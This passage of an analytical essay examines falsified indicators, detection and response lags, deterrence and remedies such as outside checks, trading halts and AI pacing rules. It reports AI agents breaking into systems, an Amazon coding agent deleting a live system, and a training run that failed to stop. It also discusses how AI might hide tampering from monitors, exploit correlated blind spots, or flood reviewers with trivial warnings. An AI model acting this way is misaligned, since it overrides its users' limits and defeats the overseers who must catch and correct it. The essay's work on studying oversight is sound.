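When the response lag is long, the ministry gains most by ignoring stealth. At 30,000 tonnes a month, it passes 200,000 tonnes in the seventh month, more than five months after the alarm. The conflict between stealth and speed therefore protects people only if somebody acts on alarms promptly. Argentina's government could publish crudely falsified statistics for almost nine years because exposure did not lead to a response.

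Falsification can also be both hard to detect and quick to take effect when a decision depends on a threshold. A country with a true deficit of 3.1% of GDP needs to hide only 0.2 points to get below the limit for joining the euro. Ordinary revisions could explain a gap of that size, and the falsifier doesn't have to accumulate small effects over time, because the single decision to admit the country has permanent effects.

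A fast AI system can create the same problem without a threshold if decisions become more frequent but updates to the indicator do not. Suppose a small bias in a monthly price index costs €10 per decision. A program that makes 100 decisions a day using the index loses €1,000 a day, and one that makes 10,000 loses €100,000. Anyone checking the index still gets only one new observation a month, so the bias is no easier to find.

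If every decision produced its own evidence, such as whether a loan was repaid, making decisions faster would also give monitors data faster. Detection might then take roughly the same number of decisions but far fewer days. Fast decisions are therefore much more worrying when they rely on slow indicators than when their results also arrive quickly.

A falsifier who can change all the records by matching amounts doesn't face the conflict. Few falsifiers have that much access, but a system that produced most of the records itself might.

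### Whether early failures lead to correction

The model treats each falsification as the first, although people learn from scandals. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examines such learning for AI systems that try to gain power against their developers' wishes. Weaker systems are easier to stop and more likely to misbehave where somebody will catch them. Their failures can serve as "warning shots" that lead to product recalls, new laws and treaties.

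Carlsmith gives some historical grounds for optimism. Accidents at nuclear plants contributed to a large reduction in nuclear power use in countries such as the United States, and people have largely refrained from cloning humans. He thinks corrective measures "could well be enough to avert catastrophe". He put the probability of existential catastrophe from such systems by 2070 at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in 2022, so he didn't consider correction certain.

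In the model, learning from failures shortens the detection lag *d* and the response lag *R*. But the chance of acting in time depends only on the ratios between these lags and the time to lock-in, so if lock-in comes faster, the lags have to shrink in the same proportion to keep that chance the same. Suppose a scandal leads people to halve a detection lag of six months and a response lag of twelve. If lock-in still takes 60 months on average, the chance of acting in time rises from 74% to 86%. If AI also halves the time to lock-in, the chance stays at 74%, and if lock-in takes only 12 months, it falls to 49%.

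Carlsmith identifies several ways in which correction could fail:

- AI capabilities may advance so quickly that people have little time to learn from one failure before more capable systems arrive.
- Safer systems may cost more or do less, which puts cautious companies at a disadvantage against reckless ones.
- Developers may fix the behaviour they saw without fixing its cause. Penalising a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that somebody would detect.
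- More capable systems are better at predicting what people will notice, so warnings may become rarer even if the underlying problem remains.

A drop in reports of tampering is hard to interpret, because tampering may have become less common or the systems may have become better at hiding it. Independent checks on a random sample of cases could help to tell these apart, but only if they can detect tampering that the normal monitors miss.

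Carlsmith uses climate change as an example of a warning that was not enough. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and a consensus began to form in the 1980s, but emissions continued because many of the people who could reduce them had reasons not to. Carlsmith acknowledges that harm from AI may be more immediate and easier to attribute, which would make a quick response more likely.

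The Greek deficit scandals are more relevant here, and they support both sides. The second was detected much faster than the first, but Eurostat got stronger powers only after the second. Oversight did improve after these failures, but too slowly to keep up with Greece's borrowing.

AI developers have also had warnings, including the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026. OpenAI took far less time to notice the September incident than the Medicare breach in June, but the monitoring differed, so the faster detection is weak evidence that the company had learned from the June breach.

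### Penalties that arrive after lock-in

A correction that comes too late to change the outcome may still allow the falsifier to be punished. If potential falsifiers expect this, some will not falsify the figures. Greece could not leave the euro when the deficits came out, and Wirecard's shareholders could not get their money back, but prosecution was still possible in both cases.

Suppose a falsification is worth *G* to the person who commits it, the penalty costs that person *F*, and the chance of ever having to pay it is *q*. A purely calculating falsifier will refrain if

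q × F > G

If *q* is one third, the penalty must be more than three times the gain. The date of exposure does not appear in the formula, so deterrence can work despite a long detection lag, as long as the falsifier still cares about the penalty when it comes. A minister who expects to leave office within two years may not worry much about a scandal ten years from now.

Correction and deterrence therefore call for somewhat different improvements in monitoring, because correction needs early detection and deterrence mostly needs a high chance of detection at some point. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) describes a related disagreement among nuclear experts over whether to put more effort into detecting diversions sooner or detecting smaller ones. It also reports that many member states had begun to care more about assurance that nobody had diverted material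 than about deterring diversion through the risk of early detection.

Late penalties work differently on AI systems, because developers can penalise a system in training whenever a fraud comes to light, even years afterwards, as they do in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. This deters a system only from frauds that people will eventually recognise.

Deterrence fails most completely when success would remove the people who impose the penalty. If there is a chance *s* that the falsification puts its author beyond punishment, the condition becomes

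q × (1 − s) × F > G

With *q* at one third and *s* at 90%, the penalty has to be more than 30 times the gain. When *s* reaches 100%, no penalty is large enough. The threat of a late penalty can work well against an official who exaggerates one harvest, because the courts can still punish the official later. It works badly against a government that uses false figures to take control of the courts, or against the machines at the end of Christiano's story, which leave nobody able to punish them.

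## Faster checks and slower commitments

A late penalty does not deter a falsifier who expects to escape punishment. Other remedies have to work before lock-in, by shortening the detection lag, shortening the response lag or delaying lock-in. A remedy that does one of these well may do nothing for the others. Argentina's online price index, for example, exposed the error in the official figures but did not end it.

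### Checking official figures against outside records

A program that checks an official figure needs a second record that tracks the same quantity and that the falsifier can't alter. Online shop prices served this purpose in Argentina. A check on harvest figures could use satellite images of the fields. A check on economic growth could use electricity use, card payments or towns' lights at night, and a check on exports could use the import records of the buying countries.

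For a wheat harvest, the check could work like this:

1. Analysts use years they trust to measure how closely the image-based estimates match the true harvest.
2. When a new season's images arrive, the program estimates the harvest from them alone.
3. It divides the gap between its estimate and the official figure by the usual size of such gaps.
4. It feeds the result into a running total, as in the CUSUM procedure, and alerts a person when the total passes a threshold.

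If the estimates are typically wrong by 8%, a ministry that overstates the harvest by 20% creates a gap 2.5 times the typical error, which is suspicious after a single season. An overstatement of 2% is only a quarter of the typical error. With one false alarm allowed per 120 observations, it takes about 33 observations to detect. Most countries have only one main wheat harvest a year, so that means about 33 years. Automation therefore helps a lot when the figures are crudely false and nobody has looked, but much less when the falsifier is careful, because the monitor then has to wait for more harvests.

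Outside records also rarely prove a case. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about using public information to spot AI systems that have escaped human control. They concluded that public sources can show oddities but can't, on their own, detect such a system in real time or with high confidence, because companies hold many of the most revealing records privately. Their subject is different, but investigators of Wirecard had the same difficulty with its bank balances.

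### Prediction markets and insiders

A prediction market lets people bet on the answer to a question. A contract might pay €1 if an independent audit finds, by the end of next year, that the official harvest was at least 10% too high. If it trades at 30 cents, traders as a group put the chance at roughly 30%. Someone who knows the figure is false can profit from the contract without having to convince anyone, as short sellers of Wirecard could.

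The usefulness of a prediction market depends heavily on what settles the bet. A contract that pays according to next month's official inflation rate rewards traders for guessing what the statistical office will publish, so in Argentina it would have traded close to the false number. A contract that depends on an audit has a different weakness, because a government can prevent the payout by preventing the audit. If few people trade, a ministry could also push the price down cheaply, although it would lose money to better-informed traders. Even if the market is well designed, officials don't have to act on its price, just as they didn't have to act on Wirecard's falling share price.

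Employees often don't need the comparison because they have seen the true figure. But at the World Bank, fear kept staff silent about the altered *Doing Business* data for 32 months. If somebody had reported the changes to China's data in month 3, and the Bank had again taken two months to respond, it would have acted in month 5, just before the negotiations over its capital ended.

Protecting whistleblowers usually means banning retaliation and letting them report outside their chain of command. Some schemes also pay them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Rewards attract weak tips as well as good ones, so someone has to sort them. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies record every objection to a major decision but give the objectors' names only to an outside supervisor.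 They compare this to the cord on a Toyota assembly line, which any worker can pull to stop production without being punished.

AI may make leaks less likely. A clerk who keeps the real ledger can tell a journalist about it, but if software keeps the ledger, fewer people will have seen it. Companies could train AI systems to report fraud, though a falsifier who runs the system may be able to turn off the reporting.

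### Tests of AI systems that look for faults

Software security provides unusually clear measurements of AI checkers, because testers can plant a flaw and see whether the checker finds it. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems had to find and repair flaws in real open-source programs without human help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws, or 86%, and produced accepted repairs for 68% of those they found. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws. The average cost was about $152 per task.

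A planted-flaw test measures how much a checker misses but doesn't by itself measure how often it raises a false alarm. Anthropic (2026) publishes evidence on false alarms in a dashboard of flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these findings by 2 November 2026 and confirmed 94.2% as real, so about one in 17 was a false alarm. Nobody knows how many flaws the models missed in the same programs.

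Maintainers of the widely used program curl had much worse results. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), they rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine. That is a false-alarm rate of 76% among the 25 reports they had judged, but it comes from a small batch for one project, and Anthropic sends some reports to maintainers without outside review. Anthropic's 94.2% also uses a different standard, since it includes real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, for instance because they affect code that an attacker can't normally reach.

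Severity ratings are another source of wasted effort. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. When about nine in ten flaws are rated this severe, the ratings give reviewers little help in deciding what to read first.

A low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms if real cases are rare. Suppose an AI checker screens 10,000 public statistics a month, of which 10 are false, and catches 86% of those. If it wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, reviewers receive about 9 true warnings and 100 false ones. The two numbers become about equal only if the checker wrongly flags just one honest figure in a thousand. The flaw-finding tests don't show which rate to expect for public statistics, where an odd figure often has an innocent explanation and a program can't rerun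 a harvest to check the reported total.

### Whether AI makes sustained deception harder

*The Erosion of Secrecy Under AI-Enhanced Surveillance*, an essay on an online forum, takes an optimistic view of detection. It argues that people, companies and states leave traces whenever they act, and that these traces fit together because they come from the same events. As sensors become cheaper and AI systems compare more of the data, a fabrication has to match more records for as long as anyone keeps them, so "the space of plausible falsehoods shrinks".

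If each of ten independent records has a 20% chance of exposing an invented customer, the customer goes undetected about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). With thirty records, that falls to about once in 800 times (0.8³⁰).

The essay explicitly assumes that checking takes far fewer resources than fabricating a consistent story, which may not hold where sensors are sparse or events are erratic. More critically, it assumes that control of the sensors and computers stays dispersed. If one government or company held enough of them, by the essay's own account, falsehoods might persist almost indefinitely, except where rivals or physical reality forced a correction. The argument therefore applies better to a mid-sized company than to a state that owns the satellites, the banks and the statistical office.

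Independence can also disappear when many organisations own the sensors but use similar AI models to read them. Ghanem describes the problem with a formula. For each situation, let *b* be the chance that the system doing the work makes a fault and *t* the chance that the checker misses it. If the two make their errors separately within each situation, then

chance that a fault escapes = average(b) × average(t) + covariance(b, t)

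The covariance is positive when faults are more common in the situations where the checker is more likely to miss them. Suppose half of a company's accounts are simple and half are complicated. In the simple ones, an AI bookkeeper makes a serious error 1% of the time and an AI auditor misses 10% of errors. In the complicated ones, the figures are 9% and 90%. Multiplying the average error rate by the average miss rate gives 5% × 50%, or 2.5%. The true escape rate is 4.1%, about 1.6 times as high, which the company could not have learned from the averages alone.

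An organisation can measure this ratio by planting errors from an independent source and comparing how often the auditor misses them with how often it misses the bookkeeper's own errors. Buying the auditor from a different vendor may not be enough, because vendors train on much of the same public data. Ghanem cites research that found that language models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. AI systems that build, defend and test the same software may also fail together, but this is still a hypothesis, and nobody has measured it directly across all three roles. Ghanem also identifies checks that don't share the models' blind spots, such as mathematical proofs and fixed rules, and the equivalent for a harvest is weighing it on a weighbridge.

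The optimistic essay predicts that when lying about facts becomes harder, people will instead compete to control which facts others notice. Reviewers with limited time are vulnerable to this because extra warnings lengthen delays. Suppose an office can review 50 warnings a week. If an average of 45 arrive each week, at random times, and reviews vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives an average delay of 1/(50 − 45) weeks, or about a day and a half. At 49 a week, the average delay is a full week. At 60 a week, the backlog grows by ten every week, and after a year a new warning waits more than ten weeks.

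A falsifier could exploit this by generating real but trivial discrepancies. More sensitive detection would then lengthen the detection lag, because it would produce more trivial warnings, and an important warning can't convince anyone until someone reads it.

### Software flaws in 2026: quick finds, slow repairs

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to use its most capable models to find flaws in important software. The project's open-source work provides a rare public record of what happens when machines find problems faster than people can deal with them.

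| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after this review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly | 3,225 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

People had reviewed about a sixth of the candidates. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledged that the bottleneck was human capacity to validate findings. The new service lets maintainers request scans of their own projects, which moves much of the checking from Anthropic to them. Cornelißen writes that curl's maintainers responded to a flood of reports from all sources by accepting low- and medium-severity reports only in public.

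Anthropic's ledger of individual flaws shows even fewer repairs. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's review found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. That makes about 4% fixed, compared with 12% using the dashboard's count of 629. Cornelißen explains that the larger count includes every patch maintainers have released, whether or not they answered the report. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, and Cornelißen runs a smaller flaw-finding service, so neither is disinterested.

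A snapshot like this makes repair look slower than it is, because many reports were new. Anthropic added 4,613 entries to the ledger between 8 September and 2 November, so maintainers probably had only weeks to deal with many of them. The count may also miss some repairs. Another 1,650 entries or so are duplicates, and VulnCheck suggests that other people found and fixed some flaws while the reports were pending.

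Even so, recent reports don't account for the whole backlog. The ledger already had 2,736 entries at the start of those eight weeks, but only 15 more flaws were marked "fixed" during them. Anthropic also says some serious flaws have passed its 90-day deadline without public disclosure. If maintainers had made all 629 patches since the project's launch and kept up that pace, they would still need about four years to patch the remaining flaws Anthropic has already reported.

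The record is good evidence that easier detection can move a backlog elsewhere instead of shortening it, but it is a limited guide to falsified indicators. A software flaw is easier to prove, since anyone can run the faulty program and watch it crash. Maintainers also generally want their programs to work, whereas Argentina's statistical office had no such interest in an accurate index, so correction there was slower for reasons that have little to do with reviewers' time.

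On the other hand, a country has one main inflation rate to correct, not 38,000. A government that wanted to correct it could assign a whole agency, whereas open-source maintainers are often a few volunteers. Many of the unrepaired flaws may also matter little. VulnCheck had found attackers using only two of the 442 officially catalogued flaws that it credits to Anthropic. Maintainers may be right to leave minor flaws alone, so the number of open reports is a poor measure of harm.

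### Authority to act on a warning

A better detector won't solve the problem of slow action. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that the ability to build AI systems, the ability to check them and the authority to stop them belong to different parties, with no structure connecting them. They want companies to name the person who can stop a system and to test the stop under independent observation. A company that has never used or tested its stop should say so. Testing matters because a stop can fail, as it did in September 2026, when an OpenAI training run that should have stopped automatically kept going.

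They also want each company to publish how long it takes to build a system next to how long it takes to check one. If building takes two months and checking takes three, the company either releases unchecked systems or accumulates a backlog.

For some decisions, a single objection might be enough to stop the process, as in a rocket launch, where any station can hold the countdown. This shortens the response lag because the objector doesn't have to persuade anyone first, but it also causes more false stops. If ten people each wrongly object to 2% of sound launches, independently of one another, they will halt about 18% of them. That may be acceptable for an irreversible decision that comes up twice a year but not for a payment system.

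People can also agree on a trigger in advance, as Wirecard's lenders had done. A grain board could adopt a rule to pause exports whenever the official harvest figure exceeds the satellite estimate by more than 15%. The board would debate the threshold in a quiet year so that it wouldn't have to argue about the minister's honesty during a bad harvest.

### Trading halts and cancelled trades

Stock exchanges apply this idea to some of the fastest decisions in the economy. In the United States, all share trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, except late in the day. A fall of 20% ends trading until the next morning.

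The evidence on halts is mixed. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Prices began to recover just after an automatic five-second pause in a heavily traded futures contract. The pause probably gave buyers time to return, though we can't tell from one episode whether they would have stayed away without it. In March 2020, early in the pandemic, the rule that halts trading when the index falls 7% took effect on four days, and on three of them the index still closed more than 7% down. Those falls followed real news, so there was no error for the pause to expose.

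A trading halt can also cause the fall it is meant to interrupt. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and a closure for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Investors hurried to sell before a halt could stop them. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator then suspended the rule.

Exchanges can cancel some trades afterwards. After the 2010 crash, they cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their level shortly before. Because cancellation needs a cut-off, someone who had sold at half the normal price got nothing back. Cancellation also works only while exchanges can still identify both sides and recover the shares and the money.

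Neither tool is designed to detect false information. During the false tariff report of April 2025, the S&P 500 never fell by the 7% needed to trigger the market-wide pause, and a sharp rise doesn't trigger it. A 15-minute pause would have given the Associated Press time to deny the false tweet of 2013, but it wouldn't help against a falsified price index that outsiders need 13 months to measure.

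### Decisions that people can unwind

Most public decisions allow much longer delays than a stock market does. A government can make a payment provisional, so the recipient must return it if the figures behind it turn out to be false. This only works if the money can be recovered, so a bank can hold part of it in a separate account until an audit is complete.

Contracts can deal with false figures in a similar way. An inflation-linked bond could specify a second index, compiled by someone else, for use when the two differ by more than a set amount for a year. This would have given investors in Argentina's bonds some protection. Greek entry to the euro is a harder case. European leaders could have removed the legal obstacle to reopening the decision by making membership conditional on an audit of the deficits. But the practical obstacle would have remained once Greeks were using the euro,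 so the audit would have had to come before entry.

Staged commitments limit how much a government spends before it can discover a false forecast and cancel the project. In the €10 billion railway example, an auditor exposes the false forecast after 12 months, and cancellation takes another 12. If the government spends evenly over nine years, it loses about €2.2 billion. If it spends only €0.5 billion on surveys and design during those two years, it loses about €1.7 billion less.

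Staging costs something when the forecast is honest, because the railway opens later. Let *p* be the chance that the forecast is false and that the check will reveal this in time. Waiting is worthwhile if

p × loss avoided > (1 − p) × cost of delay

If opening a sound railway late costs €100 million, the government should wait whenever *p* is above about 6%, and *p* can be that high even if passenger forecasts aren't very unreliable.

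The same reasoning suggests letting AI systems act quickly only where people can undo the result. Ghanem would set a system's freedom to act by five criteria: how serious the consequences are, whether people can reverse them, how urgent the action is, how easily someone can verify it and how exposed it is to an adversary. Bollinger and colleagues describe a case from December 2025 in which reversibility was not taken into account. An Amazon coding agent assigned a routine bug decided that the most efficient fix was to delete and rebuild the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. A rule that let the agent edit code freely but required approval for deletion would have prevented the outage.

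Where some irreversible decisions have to go ahead, a cap on their number can keep the total loss bearable:

most decisions per day = reserves / (loss per decision × days until correction)

The export agency from the earlier example has €50 million in reserves and can lose €1,000 on each wrong licence. If exposing and correcting a false harvest figure takes 18 months, the agency can issue about 91 licences a day and still cover its possible losses. Halving the correction time doubles that limit to about 182, so an agency that wants to issue licences faster has a reason to pay for faster checks.

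A cap of this kind can fail when decisions can be reversed individually but not together. For example, a city can cancel any one contract with an AI supplier, but it may be unable to cancel them all once it has moved every department to the supplier's software and dismissed the staff who knew the old system. Someone has to keep track of the combined commitments, and should not rely on the AI system's description of which actions are reversible.

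### Waiting before AI builds better AI

The largest waiting-period proposals of 2026 concern AI development. They are relevant to falsified indicators because developers judge their models by test scores, and a model that has tampered with its scores could help design its successor before anyone notices.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for the ability to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. The signatories argued that competition discourages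 any company or country from slowing on its own.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma in its headline. Every company might prefer that all of them wait, but each gains by going ahead while the others wait and loses by waiting alone. This explains why the signatories wanted governments involved, since a company can slow only its own work.

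In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would be based on risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace development generally. Under the speed limit, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend that period substantially. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version as an experiment, and it delayed one large training run by six weeks.

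How much a wait helps depends on how long it takes to detect faults. If an undetected fault has the same chance of being detected every day, the chance of detecting it during a wait of *w* days is 1 − e^(−w/d), where *d* is the average detection lag in days.

| Average detection lag | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 21% | 63% | 77% |
| 6 months | 7% | 28% | 39% |
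| 24 months | 2% | 8% | 12% |

A 90-day wait would often be long enough to detect incidents like the Medicare breach, which OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice, but not always long enough to respond to them as well. It would usually be too short to detect a deception that lasts as long as a typical accounting fraud. The wait also helps only if people use and examine the model in the meantime, which the proposal allows because it restricts just one use of the model.

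Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the waiting period but considers it too short. He used the model built by his forecasting group, AI Futures Project, to estimate its effect, on the generous assumption that it applied to every small improvement from January 2027. In the median result, the waiting period delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the point at which AI can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version delayed them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These medians come from very wide distributions. Lifland thinks that many years of slower development are necessary, and that this probably requires an agreement with China.

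Other critics question who would set the pace, or whether anyone could. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) objects that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to regulate and asks whether the industry should police itself. The November plan partly addresses this by giving powers to government, although a company that drafts the rules can still shape them in its favour. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that a slowdown was "literally impossible", since some competitors would never agree. He was discussing a proposal Anthropic made in June, before several of those competitors publicly backed a slower pace. But public support is easy to give, and it doesn't show that they would accept a binding limit.

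### When waiting does harm

Amodei calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei's narrower point that the United States has enough of a lead, and other ways to restrain China, to take reasonable precautions. If the waiting period delays automated research by only two months, as Lifland estimates, a rival outside the rule gains roughly two months. A rule strict enough to delay research by years would let the rival gain years, unless it accepted the rule too.

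Delay also postpones benefits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI research leads to cures sooner, some people will die because of a delay. Proponents of delay can reply that a serious accident might set medicine back further, but neither side can reliably estimate the size of the effect it describes.

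In software security, waiting to disclose a flaw is becoming more dangerous as AI improves. Researchers who find a flaw traditionally give the maintainer 90 days to repair it before they publish the details. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for serious flaws reported from January 2027 and 45 days for others, because another model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw while the maintainer works. Anthropic will agree to longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and keeps a seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are already using. A single deadline for all flaws would be simpler, but too long for some and too short for others.

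In an emergency, waiting can be the irreversible choice. If a district reports that its food has run out, a government that spends three months checking may confirm the report only after people have starved. If it sends food at once and the report proves false, it has wasted some money but can recover part of the grain. The inequality for the railway is reversed here, because the harm from delay is enormous and the loss from acting on a false report is small.

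The safer default is therefore the action that leaves more options open, which isn't always inaction. Chinese officials who doubted the harvest reports in 1959 could have left more grain in the villages and collected it later if the reports proved true. Once the state had exported grain, they had no equivalent way to return it to the villages.

If emergencies are exempt from checks, a false report of a crisis can get a decision past all of them. A government can limit the damage by making emergency powers expire after, say, 30 days unless a separate body renews them on fresh evidence. Food deliveries could start immediately, but permanent changes, such as selling the grain reserve, would still have to wait until someone had physically counted the grain.
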